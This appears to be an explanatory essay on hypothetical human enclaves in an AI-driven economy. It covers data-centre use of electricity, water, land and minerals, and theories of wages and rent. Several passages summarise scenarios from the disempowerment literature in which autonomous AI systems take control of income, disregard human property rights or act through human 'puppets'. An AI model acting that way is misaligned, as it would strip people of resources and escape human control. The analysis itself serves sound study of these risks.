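# What Human Enclaves Would Hold That an AI-Driven Economy Would Want

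## What a human enclave is and what it could hold

A human enclave is a territory that people still own and govern while an AI-driven economy operates around it. In such an economy, AI systems do most of the work and their needs (computers, factories, power stations) drive most new investment, whoever formally owns those systems. No human enclave exists today. The idea comes from discussions of advanced artificial intelligence, as one answer to where people would live, and on what terms, if machines took over most work. People would keep part of the world, and the AI-driven economy would have the rest.

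In some scenarios, humans keep most of the Earth's land. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, the economist describes computer emulations of human brains, called "ems", that crowd into a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". That arrangement may not last, because a growing AI economy needs land, electricity, water, minerals and sunlit area, and any enclave has some amount of each. How long an enclave keeps these resources presumably depends on what they are worth to outsiders, what it would cost outsiders to get them, and how fast demand rises. A poor enclave is not necessarily safe, since even a desert that few people would fight over has a good deal of sunlight.

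### Three forms an enclave could take

An enclave could be a whole state whose people stay in charge of its government and economy while its neighbours hand most of theirs to machines. Such a state makes its own law, controls its border and may have an army. It also has no higher authority to appeal to when a stronger neighbour breaks an agreement. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that abstaining from AI would work for long, because they expect competitors that adopt it to eventually displace those that resist it.

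A treaty-reserved territory has a narrower kind of self-rule, inside or beside a larger power that has promised to respect it. The nearest existing model with a large documentary record is the American Indian reservation. The US Bureau of Indian Affairs defines a reservation as land set aside for a tribe as a permanent homeland, whether by treaty or other agreement, executive order, statute or administrative action. The federal government holds title to the land in trust, and holds about 56.2 million acres this way for tribes and individuals (roughly 227,000 square kilometres, a little less than the area of the United Kingdom). Territories with this same legal status can differ almost completely in the resources they hold. The Navajo Nation's reservation covers 16 million acres across three states, while many others cover less than 1,000 acres. The smallest is a 1.32-acre parcel in California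 that contains the Pit River Tribe's cemetery.

Reservations are generally exempt from state jurisdiction, including state taxes, except where Congress specifically authorises it. This exemption gives them real protection, but Congress can change its terms. An enclave would have the same problem if its protection rested on a promise made under the AI-driven economy's own law.

The weakest form of enclave is private land inside an AI-driven economy, such as a farm or a family-owned island. Its owners decide what happens on it, within limits that other people or systems set. They do not write the tax code or run the courts, so such land only partly meets the "govern" half of the definition. For example, if assessors value a plot for a land tax by its most profitable use, and that use is a data centre, the family living there may owe more each year than it earns.

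### Stocks, flows, connections and legal status

Minerals and land are stocks, things that stay in place until someone uses or occupies them. Mining uses up ore. Land does not run out, but a hectare under a data centre can no longer be grazed, and the value of the lost grazing is part of the project's opportunity cost, meaning the value of the best alternative use given up. A revaluation occurs when new technology, new demand or a discovery raises a stock's worth to outsiders, even if the stock itself has not changed. A salt flat, for example, is nearly worthless until manufacturers want the lithium in its brine. Because values can change in this way, a "low-value enclave" is defined as one whose assets were worth little to outsiders when it received its protection.

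Sunlight, wind and rivers are flows, so an enclave can use them only as fast as they arrive. Whoever controls the surface of the land also controls the sunlight that falls on it, but a river has usually crossed someone else's territory first.

Connections are assets that an enclave has because of its location, such as access to an electricity grid or a route for a transmission line or fibre-optic cable. They take up little room but may be the most valuable thing an enclave has. A strip of barren ground, for example, could be valuable because it lies between a large power station and a cluster of data centres. But a neighbour can destroy most of a grid connection's value by disconnecting the line, without crossing the border.

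An enclave's least tangible holding is its legal status, which includes self-government and any exemption from outside rules or taxes. For the inhabitants, this status makes the place an enclave, but it may also attract outside developers if permits are quicker or taxes lower inside the boundary. A survey of soil and ore would not include it, and so could rate a territory as worthless even though companies were eager to enter.

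### Units of power and energy

Electricity matters to nearly all of these holdings, and its units are easy to confuse. Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used, measured in watts. Energy is measured in watt-hours, so a 2-kilowatt heater that runs for three hours uses 6 kilowatt-hours. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt is a million, and a gigawatt is a billion. A terawatt-hour is a thousand gigawatt-hours.

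Average power is the energy used in a year divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. A home that uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year has an average power of 0.4 kilowatts, even if it draws 4 kilowatts while the oven is on. One gigawatt running all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours, as much as 2.5 million such homes. A power station's average power can be far below its nameplate capacity. A solar farm with a capacity of 1 gigawatt might average 0.2 gigawatts because of nights and clouds.

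The land needed to meet a given electricity demand depends on power density, the average electricity produced per square metre. At an illustrative 10 watts per square metre, producing an average of one gigawatt takes 100 square kilometres. At half that density, it takes 200.

### How pressure could reach an enclave

Some of the pressure would come from ordinary offers to buy land. A data-centre company might offer a farmer five times the local price for a field beside a transmission line, and the farmer might accept. The sale would wrong nobody, but if enough neighbours also sold, the community could lose the land that made it viable without anyone having decided that it should. This is more likely where separate owners can each sell for sensible reasons than where the community holds its land jointly and can refuse as a body.

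The prices an enclave pays for necessities can rise even if nobody touches its land. Suppose a town inside an enclave buys its electricity from a regional grid. If new data centres join the grid and bid up the price, the town pays more for pumping, heating and refrigeration, even though it still owns everything it owned before.

Diversion affects shared flows, such as rivers. If a power station upstream evaporates river water for cooling, less reaches the enclave's fields. The enclave may have a good legal claim, but it has to pursue it while its crops dry out, possibly in a court on the other side's territory.

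A taking is the transfer of an asset without the holder's free consent, by force, law or compulsory purchase. Invasion is one example. Another is a government ordering a landowner to give up a strip of ground for a transmission line and paying compensation the landowner never agreed to. A taking can also remove legal status rather than land, as when a legislature cancels a tax exemption.

These channels can reinforce one another. A town that can no longer afford electricity becomes more willing to sell land, and a farm without water sells for less. An outsider who could seize an asset also has more bargaining power when making an offer for it, so a signed contract is weaker evidence of free consent than it appears.

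### The claim that people could lose out while output grows

Kulveit and colleagues give the best-known argument that such pressure would come from ordinary economic competition. They argue that humans can gradually lose influence as machines replace them in the economy, the state and culture, without any coordinated grab for power by AI systems. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and influence shrinks although they may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure what they need. In the absolute case, they say, AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials even while total output grows.

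A region can produce more overall while its people end up with less. It might generate 10 gigawatts of average power, of which people use 4 for their homes, farms and hospitals. Some years later it might generate 30 gigawatts and produce far more of almost everything. If AI infrastructure outbids other users for 28 of the 30, people have 2 gigawatts, half of what they had when the region was poorer.

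To get from today's economy to that outcome, the argument has to pass through roughly these steps:

1. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at nearly all work. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect competitive machine alternatives in almost every social role, but the argument takes continued progress as given. The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption that gradual-disempowerment accounts share.
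2. Firms and governments adopt these systems because those that hold back lose ground to those that do not. This step is argued at length.
3. People lose income from work, and with it political weight. This too is argued: a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to look after citizens whose labour it no longer needs.
4. Uses of land and energy that serve the AI economy outbid uses that serve people. The reasoning is economic and qualitative, and it draws on earlier work.
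5. The supply of these resources grows too slowly to satisfy both. This is mostly an assumption, since the argument contains no estimate of how much land or power the AI economy would want, or by when.
6. Property law, taxes or political action fail to keep enough for people. Kulveit and colleagues do argue that economic power would erode political protection, but it does not follow that every protection would fail everywhere.

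Step 4 builds on earlier work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) speculated about how to save humanity from a "Malthusian destiny" once machines surpass human intelligence. The phrase recalls Thomas Malthus's argument that population growth would press against limited means of subsistence. In a slide presentation, Korinek (2021) named land and energy as the main scarce factors in the long run, with productivity gains going to their owners.

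Higher bids can price out people who own no land and must buy everything, but an enclave is an owner as well as a buyer. The bids that raise its electricity bill may also raise the income it could earn from its land. Whether it ends up better or worse off depends on what it holds, what it has to import and whether outsiders respect its title. The claim about absolute disempowerment therefore fits best for an enclave with little to sell and much to buy, which counts against the idea that poverty protects enclaves.

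Step 4 also holds only under certain conditions. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with one good that automation makes cheap and another, such as land, in fixed supply. The rent on the fixed good rises only if total real spending on the cheap good falls. If buyers respond to the lower price by purchasing so much more that total spending rises, rent falls. The result deserves caution because Song used generative AI extensively for the derivations and the draft, and states in the preprint that a final manual check of the proofs is still to come. The basic model also treats land as something that people consume and that producers of the automated good do not need, so it leaves out the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Song does show that the argument that land becomes expensive because AI makes output cheap is missing a premise about demand.

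### Human demand for AI and decisions by AI systems

At present, people and firms want resources for AI. A company's executives choose a site, a utility agrees to serve it, and a government grants or refuses the permits. All of them answer in some degree to shareholders, courts or voters. In a possible future, AI systems would make those decisions themselves and keep the proceeds. Today's land deals and power prices can show which assets AI infrastructure needs and how human institutions respond to demand for them, but they are much weaker evidence of how AI systems would treat people's property if nobody could overrule them.

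In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) describe a sequence of scenarios without assigning them probabilities. They define transformative AI as systems that let machines do every economically valuable task better than people, and they state that it has not arrived. At first, human-owned companies collect the income from it. Later, autonomous systems may control that income, either because managers under competitive pressure gave them the authority or because they took it. If these systems still respect human property, the human and AI economies accumulate capital side by side, and the human share of the total gradually approaches zero. But the two economies may come into conflict over scarce resources such as energy, land or minerals, and sufficiently capable AI might disregard human property rights altogether. A footnote allows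 for an exception if the AI economy operates entirely in space. The paper's policy analysis assumes that humanity avoids an AI takeover.

For one purpose they treat foreign owners and autonomous AI as the same thing, because income that goes to either leaves the domestic population. That is reasonable for studying inequality at home. But an enclave has to consider who might take what it holds, because the consequences for the taker, such as fighting, litigation, delay, lost reputation and retaliation, depend on who the taker is. A company that evicts a village may face a lawsuit and a boycott. An AI system might face either, or neither, depending on who runs the courts and who its customers are.

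The change from one situation to the other may have no clear date. Growiec and colleagues suggest that an AI system could gain legal personhood, sign agreements on behalf of a parent company, or work through human "puppets". In each case, the buyer who comes to an enclave with an offer for its land could be human.

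## Measurements of what AI infrastructure uses today

Researchers can estimate how much electricity, land, water and metal AI infrastructure uses, but some of these estimates are much more certain than others. The world totals are all small, but the use can be very large for a single county or river valley, which is the scale at which an enclave would experience it.

### Electricity

A data centre is a building full of computers, together with the equipment that powers and cools them. The most widely used estimate of how much electricity data centres use comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) puts the figure at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 1.5% of the world total. That is an average power of about 55 gigawatts.

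About a third of this went to AI. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which uses IEA data, gives 155 terawatt-hours for AI-focused data centres and 330 for the rest, which handle work such as email, video streaming and online banking. The AI-focused facilities drew about 18 gigawatts on average, or 0.5% of the world's electricity. The split is approximate, because one building can do both kinds of work. AI's share is rising fast. According to the IEA, consumption by AI-focused facilities grew by 50% in 2025, against 17% for data centres as a whole.

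These totals come from a model, because most operators do not publish meter readings. The IEA starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship and estimates the average power of each one:

average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

Utilisation is the share of a server's capacity in use. For example, a server that draws 4 kilowatts when idle and 10 at full load averages 7 kilowatts at 50% utilisation. The IEA then adds the electricity used by storage and network equipment, and multiplies the sum by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by what its computing equipment uses. In 2025 the computing equipment used 352 terawatt-hours and the average PUE was 1.38, which gives the 485 terawatt-hour total.

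Other estimates differ widely from the IEA's. Our World in Data compares the IEA's total with an estimate of 788 terawatt-hours from the data company S&P Global, which includes cryptocurrency mining. Mining probably uses 150 to 200 terawatt-hours, or between half and two-thirds of the gap between the two totals. E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* reports figures from a think tank, the International Data Center Authority, that are higher than the IEA's for the United States (256 terawatt-hours against 224) and much lower for China (74 against 117). By any of these estimates, data centres use at most a few per cent of the world's electricity.

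The world's data centres had 114 gigawatts of installed capacity in 2025, but their average load was 48% of that. A campus that its developer describes as "1 gigawatt" may therefore use about half the electricity you would expect from that label.

Electricity has to reach a data centre by wire at the moment the computers need it, so the constraint is local. The United States accounts for 46% of the electricity data centres use worldwide and China for 24%, while data centres in all of Africa use 1.6 terawatt-hours. Data centres take about 5% of US electricity, more than 20% of Ireland's and more than a quarter of Virginia's. So far, developers have mostly chosen sites near cities rather than in remote enclaves. Of 21 very large US AI data centres the IEA examined, with planned capacities from 600 megawatts to 5 gigawatts, 19 were within 65 kilometres of the centre of a city of at least 100,000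 people.

### Land for the buildings

The computers themselves need very little land. According to the IEA, a current AI rack (a cabinet of servers) draws about 130 kilowatts and occupies less than one square metre. Seven thousand of these racks would draw about 0.9 gigawatts and, without aisles between them, would fit on a football pitch.

The rest of a site goes to aisles, cooling plant, electrical substations, backup generators, roads and a buffer between the machinery and the neighbours. A plausible assumption is 2 to 4 square kilometres per gigawatt of capacity. The 500-acre site planned at Page, Arizona, is about 2 square kilometres.

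At 3 square kilometres per gigawatt, all the data centres in the world would occupy about 340 square kilometres, a little less than the Isle of Wight and roughly 0.0002% of the Earth's land. Older facilities draw much less power per square metre, so the true area could be several times larger, but it would still be negligible globally. Developers compete for the small fraction of land that already has a strong grid connection, fibre-optic cable and permission to build.

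### How cooling uses water

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, and a cooling system has to carry that heat outdoors. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, follows the heat through a conventional data centre with evaporative cooling:

1. Air or liquid passes through the racks, picks up heat and comes out warm.
2. The warm air or liquid gives up its heat to a separate circuit of chilled water. An electric chiller, which is in effect a large refrigerator, keeps that water cold.
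3. The chiller passes the heat to a third circuit, which runs to a cooling tower outside. The tower sprays the warm water downwards through a current of outdoor air. Some of it evaporates and takes heat with it, and the rest collects at the bottom, cooler, and goes round again.

The tower needs a constant supply of fresh water, partly to replace what evaporates. Evaporation also leaves minerals behind, so operators regularly drain some of the concentrated water and replace it with fresh water.

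In closed-loop cooling, the same liquid circulates in sealed pipes and hardly any is lost. Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water circuit of a 100-megawatt data centre takes at most about 1.5 million litres, as much as eight average American homes use indoors in a year. Developers often advertise closed-loop cooling, but the term usually describes only the pipes inside the building, and the outdoor equipment that removes the heat may still evaporate water. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives the example of Meta's campus in Indiana, which has a closed-loop liquid system but will need about 30 million litres a day when complete. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) describes what appears to be the same campus and makes clear that this figure is the peak for the hottest days, so the average over a year would be lower.

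Dry cooling avoids evaporation by using fans to blow outdoor air over sealed pipes, much as in a car radiator. This works only while the liquid in the pipes is warmer than the air, by about 5°C according to Masanet's rule of thumb. If the computers can accept liquid at 45°C, a dry cooler is enough until the outdoor air reaches about 40°C. Above that, the operator has to run a chiller or spray some water.

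Dry cooling is becoming more practical because new AI chips tolerate warmer liquid. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, for instance, accepts water at up to 45°C. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated liquid-cooled data centres in 57 cities across 19 climate zones. With cooling towers and liquid entering the racks at 33°C, operators in every zone could leave the chillers off for at least 99.5% of the year. With dry coolers, the liquid had to be at 49°C to get the same result. At 45°C, dry cooling without chillers worked across 77% of the world's land area. However, warmer liquid makes the servers draw more power.

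### The trade between water and electricity

An operator who gives up evaporative cooling usually has to use more electricity. According to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, evaporative cooling commonly needs 25% to 35% less power at the summer peak than dry cooling does. But evaporative cooling uses the most water on the same hot days, when rivers may be low and the neighbours also want water.

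Operators can combine the methods. Saving water can add little to energy use or cost, at least where the climate helps. The same paper describes a two-year trial at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory in which a hybrid cooler cut water use from 1.27 to 0.70 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, with no loss of energy performance. In a Californian case, switching to dry cooling saved 12.9 million litres a month and raised total costs by 0.7%.

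Some of the water that a data centre saves may reappear at a power station. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) notes that the choice of cooling system determines whether water use happens on site or shifts to electricity consumption. Coal, gas and nuclear stations boil water to drive turbines and then have to cool the steam, often in towers like those at data centres. (Some gas plants use less steam, and wind and solar farms use almost no water while running.)

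Water withdrawal is what a power station takes from a river or aquifer, and consumption is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. Masanet's review puts withdrawal at power stations at zero to more than 200 litres per kilowatt-hour, and consumption at zero to less than 5. Withdrawal can far exceed consumption because some stations return nearly all the water they take, slightly warmer.

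Hydropower's water use is also hard to measure because water evaporates from reservoirs. Attributing all the evaporation from American reservoirs to electricity gives 84 litres per kilowatt-hour. Subtracting what would have evaporated without the dams, and dividing the rest among electricity, irrigation, flood control and other uses, gives 4.3 litres. Depending on the method, an analyst could describe an enclave's river below a dam as heavily depleted or barely affected.

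Suppose that dry cooling takes an extra 0.1 kilowatt-hour for each kilowatt-hour of computing, and that the local power station evaporates 2 litres for each kilowatt-hour it generates. For each kilowatt-hour of computing, the station would evaporate an extra 0.2 litres, while the data centre might save 1 or 2. Dry cooling would reduce total water use in this case, but it would increase water use near the power station.

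### How much water in total

Nobody has a reliable world total for data-centre water use. Masanet reviewed 31 studies and showed that differences in study design alone could make US estimates vary roughly 24-fold. Large operators often do not publish their water use by site, so analysts have to guess which cooling equipment each site has.

Zhang and colleagues found that evaporative cooling systems with liquid-cooled racks consume between 0.38 and 2.63 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing, with the high values in hot, dry places. A crude estimate is that if every data centre in the world had been in that range in 2025, they would have evaporated between 0.13 and 0.93 cubic kilometres. The real figure could be outside this range, because some data centres evaporate nothing and older air-cooled ones can use more. People withdraw about 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year,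 mostly for farming. On-site cooling is a tiny part of that, even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of five.

Data centres can still use a large part of a town's water. Zhang and colleagues cite The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, where Google's data centres consumed 355 million gallons (1.3 billion litres) in 2021, or 29% of the city's total water use. In Iowa, a cluster of data centres took 6% of its district's water in one month while OpenAI was training GPT-4. Water is heavy and cheap, so hardly anyone ships it far, and a surplus in one river basin does little to relieve a shortage in the next.

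### Minerals

The best-known figures for minerals are projections, so they belong under "what AI infrastructure uses today" only loosely. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, an investment newsletter's summary of the IEA's 2025 report on energy and AI, compares what data centres will need in 2030 with the world's total demand for each mineral in 2024:

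| Mineral | Data-centre demand in 2030 as a share of world demand in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Copper | 2% (512,000 tonnes) |
| Silicon | 2% (75,000 tonnes) |
| Rare earths | 3% |
| Gallium | 11% |

Invezz's *Data centres on track to outpace Japan’s electricity usage by 2030* (2025) also reports the gallium figure, as "over 10%". These percentages mix two years, so if world demand for a mineral grows by 2030, data centres' share of it will be smaller than the table shows.

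The more recent evidence is consistent with a modest share. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) attributes about 75% of the growth in demand for key energy minerals in 2025 to the energy sector, which includes electric cars, batteries, grids and solar panels. An AI-driven economy would presumably need a lot of that equipment too. Latitude Media's *The risks of the AI energy supply chain overlap* quotes an estimate by the minerals analyst Amanda Van Dyke that about half the materials in an AI data centre go into its supporting power infrastructure. Copper, for example, carries electricity to and within the building.

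A mineral can be common in the ground and still scarce in usable form. Mining gets the ore out. Refining turns it into a metal or compound pure enough to use, and far fewer countries do this on a large scale. The 2026 outlook reports that the largest refining country's share, averaged over the key energy minerals, reached 70% in 2025, up from 68% in 2020. For gallium and rare earths, the IEA puts China's share of refined supply at over 90%. (Invezz gave 99% for gallium a year earlier, which is compatible with that but more precise than the newer figure supports.)

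Projects announced outside the leading producing country could mine nearly 50,000 tonnes of rare earths a year by 2035. Planned refining capacity outside that country is under 40,000 tonnes, and capacity to make the metals, alloys and magnets that factories buy is only about 18,000. An enclave that sold rare-earth ore might still have to send it to the dominant refining country, which would have much of the bargaining power.

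Gallium output is even harder to expand, because gallium is mainly a by-product of aluminium and zinc production. An aluminium company decides how much to produce based on the price of aluminium. If the gallium price doubles, the company may recover more of the gallium already passing through its plant, but it has little reason to open a new mine. So an enclave with plenty of aluminium ore has no useful supply of gallium unless somebody has built the equipment to extract it.

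Unlike water and grid connections, these minerals are limited by global supply. Traders ship copper across oceans, so a shortage raises its price everywhere. A local event can therefore affect distant buyers. Before the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling and for which they have no equal substitute. The conflict temporarily cut off about that much of world production, and chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea were among the most exposed.

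### Solar area

Data centres get electricity from many sources, so there is no measured figure for the land AI uses for solar power. A useful substitute is the area solar panels would cover if they supplied all of that electricity.

A power density of 10 watts per square metre is a round assumption for a solar farm in a sunny region. It assumes that sunlight at ground level averages 200 watts per square metre over the whole year, nights included, that the panels turn 20% of that into electricity, and that they cover a quarter of the ground. The rows need gaps to avoid shading one another and to let maintenance vehicles in.

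200 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 10 watts per square metre

In a cloudy northern country where sunlight averages 110 watts per square meter, the same layout would produce about 5.5 watts per square meter. In a desert, tighter rows and better panels could raise output to 15 or more.

Solar farms averaging 10 watts per square metre would need about 5,500 square kilometres to match the average power used by all data centres in 2025, and about 1,800 to match the AI-focused ones. The larger area is about 0.004% of the Earth's land. There is ample sunlight for this, but sunny land near a city and a strong grid can be scarce.

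### A 1-gigawatt campus

These numbers are easier to judge for a single project, such as a hypothetical campus that uses a constant 1 gigawatt and gets all its electricity from its own solar farm.

| Need | Amount | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 8.8 terawatt-hours a year | Full load at all hours. At the 2025 average of 48% it would be 4.2 |
| Site | 2 to 4 square kilometres | Assumed, as above |
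| Water consumed on site | Almost none to 21 billion litres a year | Dry cooling at one end, cooling towers in the thirstiest simulated conditions at the other. Total electricity is 1.08 times computing electricity |
| Solar farm | 100 square kilometres | 10 watts per square metre, before storage losses |
| Batteries | 14 gigawatt-hours | Enough for 14 hours of night and low sun |

The solar farm is 25 to 50 times the size of the campus. Developers who buy power from the grid rarely notice this land, because someone else has already found it or because the electricity comes from gas or nuclear plants, which need much less space. An enclave could have a suitable site for the computers but no room for the panels.

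If 60% of the electricity passes through batteries that return 85% of what goes in, the farm's area rises from 100 to about 110 square kilometres. Fourteen gigawatt-hours of storage covers only an ordinary night, so a week of thick cloud or a dark northern winter would require more panels, another source of power or a connection to the grid. Reliability requires extra equipment even when fuel arrives on demand. The IEA calculates that a data centre running on its own gas generators needs 30% to 70% more generating equipment than its load alone would require.

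The upper figure for water, 21 billion litres, would cover 42 square kilometres of farmland to a depth of half a metre, a reasonable amount for a season's irrigation in a dry place. With dry cooling, the same campus could leave nearly all of that water to farmers.

Dividing the projected 512,000 tonnes of copper by the roughly 22 gigawatts of capacity that the IEA expects operators to add each year until 2030 gives a little over 20,000 tonnes per gigawatt. This estimate is rough because it combines two editions of the IEA's work. The copper for one gigawatt is less than a thousandth of one year's world demand, and the campus needs it only once but needs electricity every hour.

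### An enclave of one million people

An enclave with a million inhabitants and 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, a plot of 40 by 50 metres, would have 2,000 square kilometres of cropland. This example assumes that solar panels cover all of it with the usual gaps, that the land is sunny enough for 10 watts per square metre, and that someone outside the enclave will take the electricity whenever it is generated.

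2,000 square kilometres × 10 watts per square metre = 20 gigawatts

That is 175 terawatt-hours a year, over a third of what all data centres used in 2025 and slightly more than the AI-focused ones used. Yet the enclave is ordinary, with fields but no oil, rare metals or special location.

The inhabitants would need little of this. According to Our World in Data, the European Union uses about 17 kilowatt-hours of electricity per person per day, industry included, which is an average power of 0.7 kilowatts. A million people at that level would use 0.7 gigawatts, less than a single 1-gigawatt campus at full load. Panels on about 70 square kilometres, or 3.5% of the cropland, would supply that much.

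The 20 gigawatts is an upper bound because it requires covering every field, which would leave the enclave with no crops of its own. Its people would have to buy food or farm land that they do not currently use. Covering a tenth of the cropland would produce 2 gigawatts, enough for two campuses. Under cloudier skies, at 5 watts per square metre, the whole area would produce 10 gigawatts, or 18% of all data-centre consumption in 2025.

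Storage and transmission matter more here than for one campus. Supplying 20 gigawatts through a 14-hour night would take 280 gigawatt-hours of batteries, and sending the power elsewhere would take several large transmission lines, probably across other people's territory. An outsider might prefer to put the computers near the panels, because twenty campuses would need only 40 to 80 square kilometres and fibre-optic cable is much easier to lay than a high-voltage line. But unlike selling electricity over the border, this would put the AI economy's most valuable equipment inside the enclave.

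### Which holdings are hardest to replace

The amount of a resource that an enclave has is a poor guide to how much outsiders depend on that enclave for it. They may be able to get it from another place, or use something else. On the evidence from today's infrastructure, a reasonable order, from hardest to replace to easiest, is:

1. A refinery or deposit that supplies much of the world's gallium, helium or some other material with few substitutes. Its customers could have nowhere else to turn for years. Very few enclaves would have one.
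2. A grid connection with spare capacity near a city or existing data centres. A developer can get one elsewhere, but in many countries the wait is five to ten years.
3. Water in a hot, dry region. Nobody can cheaply bring in another river, though dry coolers can do most of the work if there is enough electricity.
4. Ordinary ore, such as copper. A new mine can take up to 15 years to open, according to Van Dyke, but buyers can replace the output of one modest mine on the world market.
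5. Sunlit land. Suitable land is abundant, and distance from the grid is the main reason to prefer one piece to another.
6. Ground for the buildings, which need only a few square kilometres.

This order is a judgement, and local conditions could change it. In a region where every other sunny plain already has solar panels, the enclave's fields would rank higher. Still, the order suggests that the million-person enclave should not overestimate the value of its 20 gigawatts. Its sunlight is plentiful and useful, but outsiders could find the same in many other places.

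Needing a physical resource also does not by itself give a company a motive to take it. A company that needs 100 square kilometres of panels could use the enclave's fields or any other sunny land within reach of its cables. It would want the enclave's fields only if the alternatives cost more, and even then it could rent them, or buy the electricity and leave the land with its owners. Technology companies already buy a lot of electricity from others. The IEA reports that they signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity in 2025, and that such contracts held by data-centre companies now cover the equivalent of almost half the sector's consumption. Whether a future buyer would keep paying depends on prices and on what it would cost to take the land instead, and measurements of electricity and water use do not include either.

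## Economic theory on who can afford land and energy when AI bids for them

In a market, people keep land and electricity only if they can pay for them or already own them. Most people pay out of wages, and an enclave's land would earn rent, so whether people can keep land and electricity depends heavily on how AI affects wages and rents.

### The case that wages fall below subsistence

Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that people may one day be unable to buy enough food with what they earn. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means technology that can replace human workers in every job, including physical work and any new jobs that appear. The argument runs roughly like this:

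1. AGI adds to the supply of labour. It is software, so its numbers can grow as fast as firms can build computers and robots, and the world's computing capacity doubles every few years.
2. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker adds to output. If labour grows much faster than the things it works with, each extra worker adds less and the wage falls.
3. At first the scarce things are factories, roads and railways. Firms can build more of these, and faster invention could keep wages up or even raise them for many years.
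4. Invention has limits. Barnett points out that productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, which exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.
5. Once invention slows, land and energy are still scarce, and investment cannot create more of them. Adding more machine workers, and more capital for them to use, then pushes wages down.
6. Without AGI, hunger would eventually stop the fall by shrinking the workforce. With AGI, wages can keep falling until they reach what it costs to power a machine worker, which may be less than a person needs for food.

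Barnett uses a standard production function to make this precise:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

In the production function Y = A L^a K^b W^c, Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (human and artificial), K is capital and W is land. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output, but the amount of land is fixed. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and that labour and capital both grow a thousandfold. Output then grows about 500-fold, the wage halves, and the rent on a hectare rises about 500-fold.

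An hour's wage now rents a thousandth of the land it used to. Better technology does not change this, because it raises wages and rents in the same proportion. If technology doubled, the wage would return to its old level, but the rent on a hectare would be a thousand times its old level. A worker without land would have to rely on food and housing coming to need far less land.

The same numbers suggest that land is a slow bottleneck, since it takes a thousandfold expansion to halve the wage. A shortage of capital can lower wages more in the short run. If labour grows a hundredfold and capital does not grow at all, the wage falls by 84%. The function also fixes land's share of income at 10% forever. If firms found ways to use less land, by building upwards or at sea, rents would rise less. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, list land and energy among the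 inputs that are hard to accumulate quickly, but find that people who expect such inputs to stop growth rarely give convincing estimates of the effect.

Barnett guesses that wages have roughly a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These are personal estimates, not results derived from the equation. Step 4 shows that invention must eventually slow down, but not that it will do so by 2125. He also notes that low wages need not mean low welfare, because people could live well on investments, government support or charity. He is optimistic overall, although he does not rule out that people lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

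Looms and lorries raised wages because somebody still had to run them, but by Barnett's definition nobody has to run AGI. This answers critics who ask why AGI should count as labour when economists usually treat machines as capital, and more capital has meant higher wages throughout the industrial era. A stronger objection is that real systems may fall short of the definition for a long time. Regulation, customers who prefer a human and distrust of AI in important decisions could all keep people in well-paid jobs, and Barnett says his odds allow for this. Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but they collapse if it becomes complete, and scarce resources that nobody can reproduce may make the fall worse.

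Another common reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but says it guarantees only that some trade is worthwhile, not that the weaker party earns enough to eat.

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, argues that an economy could let people starve and still have customers, because machines could produce entirely for other machines. A data centre that buys power to design better data centres, for example, is a customer. In Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, he compares the electricity that machines absorb to the food that people eat, since each is something a worker needs to keep going.

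### Why Restrepo expects wages to hold up

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) starts from a similar premise but reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In its model, either people or computers can do any piece of work, and replacing a person takes a certain amount of compute (computing capacity). Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Producing energy and feeding people are likely examples. Other work, such as hospitality or the arts, is supplementary. As compute grows, computers take on all of the bottleneck work, though people may keep doing some of it alongside them.

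At that point a worker's wage equals the value of the compute needed to replace her. If replacing a nurse takes two units of compute, and each unit would otherwise add $20,000 a year to output, the nurse earns $40,000 a year. She earns the same whether the economy has a thousand units of compute or a billion, so labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero as compute grows. Supplementary jobs that stay human pay less than it would cost in compute to automate them, since otherwise they would be automated.

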